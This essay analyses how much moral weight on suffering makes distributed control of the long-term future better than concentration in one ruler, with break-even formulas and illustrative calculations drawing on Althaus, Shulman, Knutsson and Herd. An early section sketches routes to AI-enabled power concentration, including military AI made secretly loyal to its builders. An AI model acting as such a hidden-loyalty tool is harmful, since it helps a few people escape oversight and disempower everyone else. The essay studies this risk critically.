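# How much extra weight on suffering tips the verdict against concentrated control of the future

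## What is being compared, and how suffering is weighed against happiness

Control of the long-term future is concentrated when one person, or a small group of like-minded people, durably decides how civilisation uses most of its resources. It is distributed when many people with differing values each hold a real share of that power through votes, property or bargaining. Which would turn out better, on average across the ways things could go, depends partly on the ethical question of how much happiness it takes to make up for a given amount of suffering.

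Suppose a single ruler would probably be kind, and a kind ruler would create more happiness than a crowd of quarrelling power-holders could. But the ruler might turn out to be cruel, and then nobody could interfere. The choice between the ruler and the crowd can depend on the suffering weight, w, which is the number of units of happiness needed to make up for one unit of suffering. Someone who holds the symmetric view, w = 1, may well prefer the single ruler, while someone who sets w at 100 may prefer the crowd even if the chance of cruelty is small. The question is how large w must be before the chance of a cruel ruler makes the crowd the better choice.

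### One ruler, many, and the cases between

Concentrated and distributed control are two ends of a scale. *The value of moral diversity* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, covers cases from a single power-holder to many millions. A coup by a handful of people is near the concentrated end. A world in which automation has shifted wealth to the owners of capital is further along, as is a world in which one country dominates and its citizens share the power. A case's place on the scale depends on more than the number of people, because those who seize power together tend to know each other and to come from similar backgrounds (the staff of one AI laboratory, for example). Twenty of them may bring little more variety of values than one.

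*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs, 2026) sets three conditions for extreme concentration. AI lets one actor or a small group acquire power, they use it to disempower most people, and the disempowerment becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A kind dictator could meet all three, so the definition doesn't settle whether people under extreme concentration would be happy or miserable.

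Until recently, a comparison like this would have been idle speculation, since no one has ever come close to ruling everything. *Extreme power concentration* (Rose Hadshar, 80,000 Hours, 2025) gives the main reasons for taking it seriously. Power is still fairly dispersed. Almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, but over two billion live in electoral democracies, no country earns more than a quarter of world income, and no company earns as much as 1 percent of it. Part of the reason is that large undertakings need many willing people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million to operate. Whoever runs such an undertaking has to persuade the workforce that the work is at least acceptable, whereas a small group with millions of capable AI systems would not have to persuade anybody.

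Hadshar describes several routes from there to concentrated control, and thinks they would reinforce one another. Someone could seize an institution outright, for example with military AI that its makers had trained to obey a head of state rather than the law, or had made secretly loyal to themselves. Small forces have managed coups without AI; ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. A company or country could also grow so rich that existing governments stopped mattering much. And those gathering power could use AI to confuse or mislead everyone who might otherwise organise against them. None of these routes leads automatically to control of the future. As Hadshar concedes, no single institution today makes all the important decisions, so a successful coup in one country might still fall far short of that control.

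The word "durably" in the definition matters as much as "one". Past tyrannies ended because tyrants died, subjects withheld their labour or rose up, or foreign rivals won. If machines do the work and the fighting, strikes and uprisings become less effective. AI systems could keep serving a dictator's aims after the dictator's death, and a single global power would have no foreign rivals.

There are decent reasons to doubt that this will happen. Automating AI research might speed progress up only a little, in which case no developer would get a lasting lead. Voters, officials and rival firms have a lot to lose and would resist if they could see what was happening. Would-be rulers who don't trust their own AI might also hesitate to rely on it for a coup. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, Stefan Torges (2026) puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at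 about 23 percent, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. Most of that risk involves a head of government; routes that involve only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8 percent. These figures are one informed person's judgement, based on gut estimates and a simple model that also uses gut estimates as input. Still, a chance anywhere near that size makes it worth asking what such a ruler would do.

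### Three kinds of controller

A benevolent controller uses a large part of the resources to make others' lives go well. Such a ruler might keep a few star systems for private palaces and monuments and leave the rest to flourishing societies. Marcus Aurelius and Lee Kuan Yew are faint historical precedents. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) lists both among people who rose to power in rather autocratic systems and enacted relatively beneficial policies.

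A malevolent controller wants some others to suffer, whether from sadism, revenge or a belief that they deserve it. Stalin, for example, gave detailed instructions for torturing victims and ordered that their loved ones watch. Althaus and Baumann use the word for people with strongly elevated levels of manipulativeness, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. The two definitions mostly cover the same people, but a ruler of ordinary temperament who sincerely believes that sinners should burn counts as malevolent here and not under theirs.

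An indifferent controller neither seeks nor prevents others' suffering, and may cause it as a side effect. An example is a ruler who wants the largest possible monuments and never asks how the workers are faring. Hadshar mentions malevolent and extremely selfish rulers together, but distinguishing them is useful because a selfish ruler has no reason to cause more suffering than the monuments require.

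Real people won't fit neatly under these labels. Malevolent traits lie on a continuum, as Althaus and Baumann stress, and a ruler could be generous to a billion subjects and vengeful towards a thousand. The comparison is ultimately between amounts of happiness and suffering, which the labels help to estimate.

The way to combine the possibilities is expected value: multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, and add up the results. The value of an outcome is its happiness minus w times its suffering. With some invented numbers:

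| | Chance | Happiness | Suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent ruler | 80% | 100 | 0 |
| Indifferent ruler | 10% | 10 | 20 |
| Malevolent ruler | 10% | 0 | 80 |
| One ruler, expected total | | 81 | 10 |
| Distributed control, expected total | | 60 | 3 |

At w = 1, one ruler is worth 81 − 10 = 71 and distributed control is worth 60 − 3 = 57, so one ruler is better. At w = 10, one ruler is worth 81 − 100 = −19 and distributed control is worth 60 − 30 = 30, so distributed control is better. The verdict changes even though every belief about what rulers are like and what they would do stays the same. The two options are equal at a break-even weight between 1 and 10, which we can calculate with a short formula.

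Giving suffering extra weight is different from disliking gambles. All comparisons here use risk-neutral expected value, so a one-in-ten chance of 80 units of suffering counts exactly as much as 8 units for certain. Suffering weights and risk aversion are easy to confuse because sharing power often makes the future less of a gamble. In one of Forethought's models, adding power-holders beyond a certain number makes the outcome more predictable but doesn't change its average, so it adds no risk-neutral expected value.

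The calculation also counts only happiness and suffering. Many people think it is unjust for a few to rule everyone else, however well they do it, and for them this is a further reason to oppose concentrated control. If political power matters only for its effects, there would be no objection to a dictator who could permanently guarantee everyone's welfare.

### Althaus's two ratios

*Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization* (2018), also by David Althaus, contains an idea closely related to the suffering weight. The essay is about how to find out what people value and what that implies for the long-term future. Althaus distinguishes two numbers that people tend to treat as one when they call themselves optimists or pessimists.

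The normative ratio is a value judgment about how important it is to reduce bad things relative to increasing good things. Someone with a ratio of 100:1 believes that reducing bad things is a hundred times as important, while at 1:1 the two matter equally. The expected ratio is a factual estimate of how much good the future will hold relative to bad, so someone with a ratio of 1000:1 thinks it will hold, in expectation, a thousand times as much good as bad. The essay reverses the direction of both ratios between its summary and its body, so the examples are the safer guide. For someone who cares only about happiness and suffering, the normative ratio is the same as the suffering weight, but most people also count bads such as injustice and goods such as love, knowledge or art.

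Whether the future is worth having depends on both ratios. The expected ratio, E, is how many units of good the future is expected to hold for each unit of bad, and the normative ratio, N, is how many units of good each unit of bad cancels. The net value per unit of bad is therefore E − N. If N is 100, that is a gain of 900 when E is 1000 and a loss of 90 when E is 10. Althaus therefore says that the more E exceeds N, the more a person should favour work that prevents human extinction, and the more N exceeds E, the more appealing it becomes to prevent enormous suffering or otherwise improve the future's quality. Practical matters such as how tractable each kind of work is can still change the choice.

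Both ratios depend on what a person counts as good and bad. Althaus imagines a hedonist whose expected ratio is 1000:1 and an AI whose expected ratio is 1:10. The two may agree on every fact about the future, even though they look like an optimist and a pessimist. The AI's ratio is low because it cares about having many paperclips and few spam emails, and both expect ten times as many spam emails as paperclips.

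Althaus built the framework to compare having a future with not having one. Ranking two futures that are both worth having also requires the amounts of happiness and suffering, because a ratio hides their scale. In the table, the expected ratio of happiness to suffering is 8.1 under one ruler and 20 under distributed control. At w = 1 the single ruler still comes out ahead, because that future contains much more happiness. At w = 10 the ratios are enough to choose between the two, because the future under one ruler is worse than no future (8.1 is less than 10) and the future under distributed control is still worth having (20 is more than 10).

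### The problem of units

All of this assumes that happiness and suffering come in units, and that assumption is shakier than the arithmetic makes it look.

Althaus proposes measuring normative ratios with questions like this one: if you could create a world in which X people live in a utopia and 100 people experience extreme suffering, what is the smallest X for which you would do it? Suppose two people both answer 10,000, or a hundred utopian lives for each tormented one. The first thinks torment is a hundred times as intense as the joys of utopia, but that a unit of suffering matters no more than a unit of happiness, so w = 1. The second thinks the two are equally intense but that suffering matters a hundred times as much, so w = 100. They would make the same choice, and nobody could tell from any answer to this question which explanation is correct. Althaus grants that the line between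 views that give suffering extra weight and views that don't is not obvious.

The same thing happens in the table. If we measure suffering in units a tenth the size, the malevolent ruler's 80 becomes 800, every other suffering figure also grows tenfold, and a weight of 10 becomes a weight of 1, so the verdict doesn't change. A weight of 10 is therefore meaningless until we know the units, and it is a mistake to apply one author's weight to amounts of suffering that another author measured on a different scale.

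Even on a fixed scale, the same person may trade different kinds of suffering against happiness at very different rates. Althaus gives the example of Anna, who would accept one minute of physical torture only in exchange for many years of flourishing, but would accept a week of depression for one hour of flourishing. If "many years" means ten, then minute for minute Anna counts torture as more than five million times as weighty as flourishing, and depression as less than a hundredth as weighty. How much weight she seems to give suffering therefore depends on which kind she is asked about.

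Althaus thinks that there are probably no objective units of happiness or suffering, and that stating a normative ratio can mislead without saying which bads and goods are being traded. One remedy is to use a separate ratio for each pairing of a kind of suffering with a kind of happiness. Another is to choose one pairing that most people can judge. Althaus suggests weighing suffering against human flourishing in a broad sense that includes virtue and friendship as well as pleasure. Whether people have anything like a single general weight is partly an empirical question. If they do, those who demand a lot of happiness in one dilemma should tend to demand a lot in others, which a survey could check.

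Anna's case matters for the choice between one ruler and many. A sadistic ruler's victims would suffer something like torture, while the suffering that persists under shared control or an indifferent ruler might be duller and more widespread. Someone who makes the same trade-offs as Anna would need a far higher weight for the first kind than for the second. Applying a single w to both would understate the case against the sadist, overstate the case against shared control and the indifferent ruler, or do both.

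## Calculating the weight at which the verdict changes

In the opening comparison, the future under one ruler held 81 units of happiness and 10 of suffering, and the future under distributed control held 60 and 3. Choosing the ruler therefore adds 21 units of happiness and 7 of suffering, so the break-even weight, w*, is 3 units of happiness per unit of suffering. Someone who thinks 2 units of happiness make up for one of suffering should choose the ruler, while someone who thinks it takes 5 should choose distributed control.

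### The formula and its four cases

The value of each arrangement is its expected happiness minus w times its expected suffering. Call the extra happiness under concentrated control the happiness gap, and the extra suffering the suffering gap. Either gap is negative if concentrated control has less. Subtracting one value from the other gives:

value of concentrated control − value of distributed control = happiness gap − w × suffering gap

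The two arrangements are equally good when the right-hand side is zero, which happens when:

w* = happiness gap ÷ suffering gap

This is the expected ratio from *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization* with one change. Althaus's ratio compares all the good in a future with all the bad, while w* compares only the extra good and extra bad under one ruler. The results can differ widely. In the opening example, the expected ratios are 8.1 under one ruler and 20 under distributed control, but w* is 3. At w = 5, both futures are worth having (the values are 31 under one ruler and 45 under distributed control), but a person still has good reason to oppose the ruler because distributed control is better.

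Dividing by the suffering gap is only safe if we keep track of its sign, because dividing an inequality by a negative number reverses it. There are four cases:

| Happiness gap | Suffering gap | Better arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Concentrated below w*, distributed above it |
| Positive | Negative | Concentrated at every weight |
| Negative | Positive | Distributed at every weight |
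| Negative | Negative | Distributed below w*, concentrated above it |

If a single ruler would bring both more happiness and more suffering, extra weight on suffering tips the verdict against the ruler. If a single ruler would bring more happiness and less suffering, for example by ending wars and then governing kindly, the weight is irrelevant because there is nothing to trade off. The weight is also irrelevant if sharing power would bring more happiness and reduce suffering by restraining cruel people.

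The last row is easy to overlook because the rulers who come to mind are tyrants. Suppose one ruler would run a safe but rather dull civilisation with 0.40 units of happiness and 0.03 of suffering. Many power-holders would produce 0.50 units of happiness but 0.05 of suffering, because rivals sometimes carry out threats against each other. The happiness gap is −0.10 and the suffering gap is −0.02, so w* is 5. At w = 1, distributed control is better, by 0.45 to 0.37. At w = 10, the single ruler is better, by 0.10 to 0. In this case, anyone who gives suffering a weight above 5 should prefer the single ruler.

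When the two gaps have opposite signs, the formula gives a negative w*, which is relevant only to someone who thinks suffering is good. When both gaps are positive and w* is between 0 and 1, even the symmetric view favours distributed control, and only someone who gives suffering less weight than happiness would choose the ruler.

The formula also gives the value lost by a wrong choice, since the difference in value equals the suffering gap times (w* − w). In the opening example, choosing the ruler loses 7 units of value if the right weight is 4, and 49 if it is 10. People whose own weight is close to w* lose little by choosing wrongly.

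### Why the size of the future cancels out

It may seem odd to compare whole futures without mentioning how long they last or how many people live in them. Thomas Sittler (2018), in *The expected value of the long-term future*, built a similarly bare model that includes both. The expected value of the future is a sum over time periods, such as centuries:

V = Σ P(t) × N(t) × Q(t)

P(t) is the probability that civilisation survives to period t, N(t) is the expected number of morally relevant beings alive then, and Q(t) is the average value of their lives during that period. Extinction lowers P, a failure to settle space lowers N, and a permanent repressive regime lowers Q, perhaps below zero.

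A model like this is useful when it gives an answer that people wouldn't have guessed. Sittler's does so for extinction risk. If the risk is a constant 1 percent per century, civilisation can expect to last 99 more centuries, and if it is 50 percent, just one. Halving this century's risk adds half a century in either case, although it sounds far more valuable in the first. Much more future is at stake when the risk is low, but there is also less risk to remove, and the two effects cancel exactly. Sittler credits the argument to Toby Ord, and it fails if the risk later falls to a very low level. People who still think that reducing extinction risk is overwhelmingly important can then see which assumptions they need to defend.

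The break-even weight, w*, doesn't depend on P(t) or N(t) if they are the same under both arrangements and the average happiness and suffering per life don't change over time. Q(t) is a net figure, so to compare rulers we have to split it into happiness and w times suffering. P(t) and N(t) then multiply the happiness gap and the suffering gap equally, so they cancel when we divide one gap by the other. Under these conditions, a civilisation of ten billion people that lasts a thousand years has the same w* as one that fills a galaxy for a billion years, although more is at stake in the larger one.

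The survival probabilities stop cancelling if the arrangement affects survival. Suppose that distributed control in the opening example carries an additional 10 percent risk of early extinction. Its expected happiness falls from 60 to 54 and its expected suffering from 3 to 2.7, so w* rises from 3 to about 3.7. That is a modest change for a large risk, but the change is larger when the happiness gap starts out small.

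Sittler assumes that the number of beings and the quality of their lives vary independently, but concedes that they are probably correlated. Kind rulers might settle more of space than cruel ones, or less. Averages per life would then be misleading. A simple fix is to count the total happiness and suffering in each possible future, as a share of the most that the available resources could produce.

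### Why a random ruler and equal shares are equally good

A fair lottery among everyone alive could give the winner control of everything. Alternatively, we could divide all resources equally and let people use their shares as they like. Under some simple assumptions, the lottery is neither better nor worse than equal division, however much weight we give suffering. Many people would still find the lottery much more frightening.

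Let there be n people. If person i controlled everything, the result would be h_i units of happiness and s_i units of suffering. Suppose that value is linear in resources, so that the same person with a tenth of the resources would produce a tenth of each. In the lottery, everyone has a 1/n chance of winning, and expected happiness is:

(1/n) × h_1 + (1/n) × h_2 + … + (1/n) × h_n

With equal shares, person i has 1/n of the resources and produces 1/n of h_i, so the total is the same sum. Replacing h with s gives the same result for suffering. Both gaps are zero, so w* is zero divided by zero, and neither arrangement comes out ahead at any weight.

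If one person in a hundred is a sadist, the lottery carries a 1 percent chance that the whole universe becomes a torture chamber, while equal shares make it certain that 1 percent of the universe does. Someone should be indifferent between these whether they give suffering a weight of one or a million, so a preference for the certain 1 percent reflects risk aversion.

Any real difference between concentrated and distributed control therefore arises because one of the assumptions fails. The most obviously false one is that whoever gains control of the world is chosen at random. Seth Herd, one of the two debaters in *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one...?*, puts plainly sadistic people at under 1 percent of humanity but thinks malevolent people are overrepresented in positions of power. The assumption that power-holders leave each other alone also fails. Neighbours may stop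 a sadist who owns only 1 percent of the universe, which can't happen if the sadist owns all of it.

A short formula covers both. Let m be the share of people who are malevolent, and suppose they would use whatever they control to cause suffering. Let k be how many times as common malevolence is among people who gain sole power, and let ρ be restraint, the share of intended cruelty that other power-holders prevent. Suffering is k × m under one ruler and (1 − ρ) × m when everyone has a share, so:

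suffering gap = m × (k − 1 + ρ)

With no selection (k = 1) and no restraint (ρ = 0), the gap is zero, as in the lottery. If 1 percent of people are malevolent, selection is threefold (k = 3) and half of all cruelty is prevented (ρ = 0.5), the gap is 0.01 × 2.5 = 0.025. If the route to power filtered out cruel people, k would be below 1 and the gap could be negative.

Trade also breaks the equivalence, mostly on the happiness side. In an example from Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal*, everyone values simulations of themselves a thousand times as much as happy, flourishing people in general, and cares next to nothing about simulations of anybody else. Without trade, each person fills their share with copies of themselves. But a million such people could agree to use all their resources to create flourishing people. Each would then get a million times as much of something they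 value a thousandth as much, which is a thousandfold gain by their own values. A lone ruler with the same values has nobody to trade with. The thousandfold gain measures how well the traders' values are satisfied, not how much happiness there is. Still, if flourishing people are happier than copies of one person, distributed control produces more happiness even though everyone's values are linear.

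Conflict works in the other direction. Sittler points to a standard result that, in one equilibrium of a war of attrition between two sides, their expected gain is zero because the fighting uses up as much value as the prize holds. That lowers happiness under distributed control without necessarily adding much suffering. Threats can do more harm. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* warns that groups might threaten to create exactly what other groups most want to avoid, and that the future could be worse than nothing if they carried out enough of those threats.

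Finally, value may not be linear in resources. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* distinguishes views on which the best achievable value grows in proportion to resources from views on which it grows faster or slower. Suppose the value of happiness grows with the square root of the resources devoted to it, while the disvalue of suffering remains linear. Suppose also that a quarter of people would fill whatever they control with happy lives, one in a hundred would fill it with misery, and the rest would create neither. The lottery then has an expected happiness value of 0.25, while equal shares have √0.25 = 0.5. Expected suffering is the same under both, so equal shares win whatever weight suffering gets.

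But diminishing returns can also apply to suffering, if the first torture chambers are worse than later ones. The lottery then has an expected suffering value of 0.01, and equal shares have a value of √0.01 = 0.1. Both gaps are negative and w* is about 2.8, so people who give suffering more weight than that should prefer the lottery. Diminishing returns on good things favour sharing at every weight only if bad things don't have diminishing returns too.

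People's behaviour may not be linear in how much they own either. Someone who wants a thousandth of the universe for personal use would gladly give away the rest as sole ruler, but would keep their whole share as one of a thousand equal owners.

### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative. One unit is the most happiness that all available resources could produce. Initially, the most suffering they could produce also counts as one unit.

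Under concentrated control, expected happiness is 0.60, assuming a 60 percent chance of a benevolent ruler who uses everything well and almost no happiness under other rulers. Malevolent rulers use everything to cause suffering, so expected suffering equals the chance of malevolence. *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (Herd, 2026) puts the chance that the person most likely to control superintelligence would be truly horrible at 1 to 10 percent, which is a convenient range to test. Under distributed control, expected happiness is 0.40, because quarrels and waste use up part of the resources. Expected suffering is 0.005, assuming one person in a hundred is malevolent and others prevent half of the intended cruelty.

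With a 3 percent chance of malevolence, the happiness gap is 0.20, the suffering gap is 0.025 and w* is 8. The table also gives results for both ends of the range, and for a version in which distributed control does much better, producing 0.55 units of happiness.

| Chance of a malevolent ruler | w* when distributed happiness is 0.40 | w* when distributed happiness is 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 | 10 |
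| 3% | 8 | 2 |
| 10% | 2.1 | 0.5 |

The weights in the table range from 40 at the top left to 0.5 at the bottom right. At the top left, someone could care forty times as much about suffering as about happiness and still just about accept a single ruler. At the bottom right, even someone who weighs the two equally would reject one. Nothing in the table is absurd, and people at either end needn't disagree about ethics.

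It is often more natural to start from a weight and work out how much risk it permits. In the version with distributed happiness at 0.40, the tolerable chance of malevolence is 0.005 + 0.20/w:

| Suffering weight | Tolerable chance of a malevolent ruler |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20.5% |
| 10 | 2.5% |
| 100 | 0.7% |

On the symmetric view, a single ruler is acceptable even if one candidate in five is a monster, provided the happiness gap is 0.20. At w = 100, the tolerable risk is slightly above half a percent. It never falls below half a percent, however large w gets, because distributed control already causes 0.005 units of suffering.

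The 20.5 percent figure is too high because the calculation keeps happiness at 0.60 as malevolence rises, which assumes that every additional malevolent ruler replaces someone who would have created no happiness. If malevolent rulers replace kind rulers at the same rate as everyone else, the tolerable chance at w = 1 is closer to 14 percent. At w = 10 and above, this correction hardly matters because the suffering far outweighs the lost happiness.

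If 60 percent of rulers are benevolent and 3 percent are malevolent, the other 37 percent are indifferent. Suppose each indifferent ruler causes 0.05 units of suffering as a side effect of whatever they are building. That adds 0.37 × 0.05 = 0.0185 to expected suffering under one ruler and lowers w* from 8 to about 4.6. An indifferent ruler causes only a twentieth as much suffering as a malevolent one, but indifferent rulers are so much more common that they add more than half as much to expected suffering as malevolent rulers do.

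Whether that counts against concentrated control depends on how much suffering distributed control would cause through neglect. If it causes the same 0.0185 units, the addition cancels and w* goes back to 8. If it causes more than 0.0435, the suffering gap turns negative and a single ruler is better at every weight. Such neglect is plausible even when power is fairly dispersed, as it was in 2016, because animals have no share of that power. Sittler cites the 65 billion chickens killed for meat that year, many of them bred to grow so fast that their legs deform.

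### Weight and efficiency

The example assumed that resources devoted to producing suffering yield as much of it as they would have yielded happiness. Carl Shulman (2012) defends this assumption in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* He imagines advanced computing hardware designed to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy ("hedonium"), and similar hardware for pain ("dolorium"). Either could be so much more intense than ordinary life that only these two would matter to the total. The net value would be the amount of hedonium times its pleasure per joule, minus the amount of dolorium times its pain per joule.

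By default, Shulman expects the two rates to be equal. In animals, pain may be stronger than pleasure because an animal loses far more offspring from a deadly injury than it gains from any single mating. A designer of minds wouldn't have to copy that imbalance.

Suppose Shulman is wrong, and a unit of resources yields r times as much suffering as happiness. If the resources that go into happiness are A and those that go into suffering are B, then happiness is A, suffering is r × B, and the value of a future is:

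A − w × r × B

The weight on suffering (w) and the relative ease of producing it (r) affect the verdict only through their product. A weight of 10 with suffering and happiness equally easy to produce gives the same verdict as a weight of 1 with suffering ten times as easy to produce. In the 3 percent case of the worked example, a single ruler is better as long as w × r is below 8. Someone who holds the symmetric view (w = 1) but thinks r is 10 should therefore choose distributed control.

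As with Althaus's question about utopian and tormented lives, the trades people would accept don't reveal how much moral weight they give to suffering. Shulman had suggested telling ordinary utilitarians from negative-leaning ones by the trade-offs they would make between hedonium and dolorium. Knutsson (2017) objects that two utilitarians might differ over such a trade-off only because they disagree about how much pleasure or pain the hardware can produce. Knutsson also doubts that the question about hardware makes sense. We wouldn't know how to begin working out whether a joule could produce more units of fear or more units of pride, and Knutsson sees no better account of what a unit of pleasure or pain is supposed to be.

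Simon Knutsson's earlier essay *What Is the Difference Between Weak Negative and Non-Negative Ethical Views?* (2016) takes this further. If people's values influence their judgments of how much suffering there is, then disagreements about the amount can't be separated, as they usually are, from disagreements about how much it matters. One person may see more severe suffering than another, even though both say they treat happiness and suffering equally.

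This is less of a problem for a break-even calculation than it sounds, because only the product counts. A person can skip both parts and just ask how many galaxies of bliss would make up for one galaxy of torment. If the answer is below 8, a ruler is the better option in the 3 percent case. But that number has to stay the same as the amounts change, and on some views Knutsson describes it doesn't. For example, each further unit of one individual's suffering might be worse than the last, which would make the weight much higher for agony than for discomfort.

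### When no amount of happiness is enough

Knutsson also describes a view on which the badness of suffering rises sharply and without limit past a certain severity. On this lexical view, no amount of happiness can make up for some kinds of suffering, so there is no w to compare with w*. As w grows without limit, the term w × suffering gap eventually exceeds any happiness gap, so only the sign of the suffering gap counts. A ruler who would bring more of this suffering is worse, even if the difference is a billionth of a unit and the choice is between paradise and an empty universe. Happiness matters only when the suffering is equal. In the worked example, the verdict goes against the ruler whenever the chance of malevolence is above 0.5 percent.

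The gap includes only the suffering that the view singles out. If the view singles out torture but not drudgery, the gap leaves out all the harm from the indifferent rulers' neglect, however many people it affects.

Such views have trouble with probabilities. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Michael Huemer (2010) argues that theories which give some reasons infinitely greater weight than others risk becoming irrelevant, absurdly demanding or paradoxical when it is only probable that such a reason applies. A view that gives priority only to torture that is certain to happen is irrelevant to the choice of a ruler who will probably be kind. If any chance of torture has priority, the view becomes absurdly demanding, because almost every decision changes that chance by some tiny amount and so becomes a decision about torture.

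Whether a lexical view counts against concentrated control depends on whether it aims to minimise the expected amount of extreme suffering or the probability that any occurs. In the worked example, a single ruler does worse on expected amount, at 0.03 against 0.005 when power is dispersed. But if one power-holder in a hundred is malevolent, a group of ten thousand is practically certain to include some. If the others prevent only half of each one's cruelty, some torture is also practically certain, whereas the chance under a single ruler is 3 percent. Someone who wants above all to avoid any torture should prefer the single ruler, unless the others can prevent nearly all the cruelty.

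### Which inputs matter most

Starting from the case with a w* of 8, and changing one thing at a time:

| Change | New w* |
|---|---|
| Chance of malevolence is 1% | 40 |
| Chance of malevolence is 10% | 2.1 |
| Distributed happiness is 0.55 | 2 |
| Indifferent rulers cause 0.05 units each | 4.6 |
| Other power-holders prevent no cruelty | 10 |
| Other power-holders prevent all cruelty | 6.7 |
| Malevolent people use 1% of what they control for cruelty | 800 |
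| Suffering is ten times as easy to produce | 0.8 |

w* changes most with the share of their resources that malevolent people would use to make others suffer, an input that people seldom discuss. The worked example assumes they would use everything. But a ruler who controls a galaxy and hates a few thousand enemies may need less than a millionth of it to make them all suffer. If the typical share is 1 percent, both suffering totals fall by a factor of a hundred and w* rises by the same factor, so only a very high weight would count against a single ruler. However, even a small chance of a ruler who wants as much suffering as possible could dominate the estimate.

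By contrast, going from no restraint to complete restraint only lowers w* from 10 to 6.7, because with threefold selection most of the suffering gap comes from who gets power. Restraint matters more without selection, when 1 percent of both rulers and everyone else are malevolent. In that case, no restraint means no suffering gap and therefore no break-even weight, while complete restraint gives a w* of 20. If sharing power leads to executed threats that add 0.02 units of suffering, w* rises from 8 to 40, and another 0.005 units would close the suffering gap entirely.

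The happiness gap varies less in absolute terms, but it is a fairly small difference between two large and uncertain numbers. A 10 percent increase in happiness under one ruler (from 0.60 to 0.66) raises w* by 30 percent, while a 10 percent increase in the chance of malevolence lowers it by about 11 percent. If happiness under distributed control would exceed 0.60, the gap changes sign and no weight on suffering favors the single ruler. Two people who agree completely about how rulers behave may still reach opposite verdicts because one expects happiness of 0.55 under distributed control and the other expects 0.65.

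With inputs this uncertain, the averaging has to come before the division that gives w*. Averaging the w* from each plausible set of inputs gives the wrong answer. If the chance of malevolence is equally likely to be 1 percent or 10 percent, the two break-even weights are 40 and 2.1, which average about 21. But the expected chance of malevolence is 5.5 percent, so the expected suffering gap is 0.05 and the correct w* is 4. The pessimistic scenarios therefore count for more than their w* suggests, and someone with a weight of 10 who relied on the average of 21 would choose the wrong arrangement.

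The weight a person starts with also affects how much effort each estimate deserves. At w = 1, a difference of 0.1 in expected happiness matters as much as the same difference in expected suffering, and since the happiness totals are so much larger, most of the disagreement is likely to be about them. At high weights, happiness may not be worth estimating. No future can hold more than 1 unit of it, so the happiness gap can't exceed 1, and w* can't exceed 1 divided by the suffering gap. With a suffering gap of 0.025, that limit is 40. Anyone who accepts the suffering estimates and has a weight above 40 can reject the single ruler without knowing how happy a kind one would make people.

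## The case that a single secure ruler would probably do good

At lower weights on suffering, the verdict depends heavily on how kind a single ruler would be. In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, Seth Herd argues that most people would use power well if it were both absolute and secure, which he says nobody's power has ever been. He thinks most people are probably wrong to expect something horrible if one person owned the universe, though history has many examples that support their fear.

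### From a little goodwill to a good future

Herd calls people basically good if they wish others more good than ill, and thinks that the vast majority meet this low bar, including most psychopaths. Such a person can still be vain, greedy and fond of giving orders. Herd suspects that powerful people have somewhat worse temperaments than average, but they usually care about children and pets, attempt some charity, and rarely torment individuals just for the sake of it.

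If that is right, the misery that rulers have caused needs another explanation, and Herd attributes it to a mixture of fear, greed, rivalry and ignorance. A king who lost his throne risked torture and death for himself and everyone he loved, so he had reason to crush anybody who might take it. Leopold II of Belgium brutalised the Congolese for rubber. Russian nobles competed partly through the wealth they squeezed out of their serfs, and some of the worst abuses happened when a noble faced financial ruin. Rulers also believed things that weren't true. One Soviet party chief assured Khrushchev that his region could triple its meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that he crippled production for years.

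Some of this evidence is thin. Herd says that everything he knows about serfdom comes from asking AI models. He also thinks that under dictatorships, mismanaged famines killed at least ten times as many people as malice did, but he grants that the ratio depends on how we count deaths that a ruler didn't want but found acceptable. If a ruler saw a famine coming and let it happen, better information wouldn't have helped the victims much.

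If a basically good ruler had a superintelligent AI that was obedient, honest and without rivals, machines would do all the work, so there would be no profit in exploiting anyone. Nobody could mount a rebellion, so the ruler would have nothing to fear from subjects. The AI would detect false reports like the meat figures. Everyone else's fate would then depend almost entirely on what the ruler wanted.

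Generosity also requires very little sacrifice when a ruler has so much. A ruler with a billion galaxies could give away a thousandth of them and hardly notice, and everyone else would have a million galaxies to share. Even a ruler who insisted on being worshipped could otherwise let people live as they liked. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* contains a similar argument that, if governments monopolise superintelligence, there might be so much of everything that most people would be all right even under an extreme dictatorship.

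Finally, Herd expects the ruler to spend decades or centuries reflecting, in conversation with the AI and with other people. Critics will call the ruler a tyrant and a buffoon, and the ruler will probably ask the AI whether they have a point. To get flattery instead, the ruler would have to order it, and would remember doing so. Few people would bind themselves to their first plans, because that would mean giving up freedom. A vain ruler might make everyone celebrate "Samday" each week for a decade or a millennium, but Herd doubts that vanity or grudges would last forever. He thinks "secure power probably purifies", and expects most people to end up wanting freedom and welfare for others while keeping a lot of resources for their own projects.

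Herd makes two arguments. In his essay, he mainly argues that long reflection will shape the outcome more than a ruler's initial values. But when a critic doubted that rulers would improve, Herd answered that they don't have to, because slight goodwill is enough when kindness requires no sacrifice. This second argument is simpler and easier to believe, but it supports a weaker conclusion. A ruler with slight goodwill and no curiosity could give everyone alive a splendid life with a millionth of the available resources and use the rest to build monuments.

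### Herd's estimates and preferences

Herd puts the chance of good to very good outcomes at 90 to 99 percent, including a substantial chance of something near the best possible, and the chance of a truly horrible ruler at 1 to 10 percent. These ranges leave almost no room for a mediocre future. Herd finds it hard to believe that someone would fill the universe with suburbs, or leave it empty except for a superyacht, and never think of anything better. He rightly calls this "an awfully weak means of reasoning". One critic compared it to a Christian being unable to imagine that anyone would go forever without trying to worship God.

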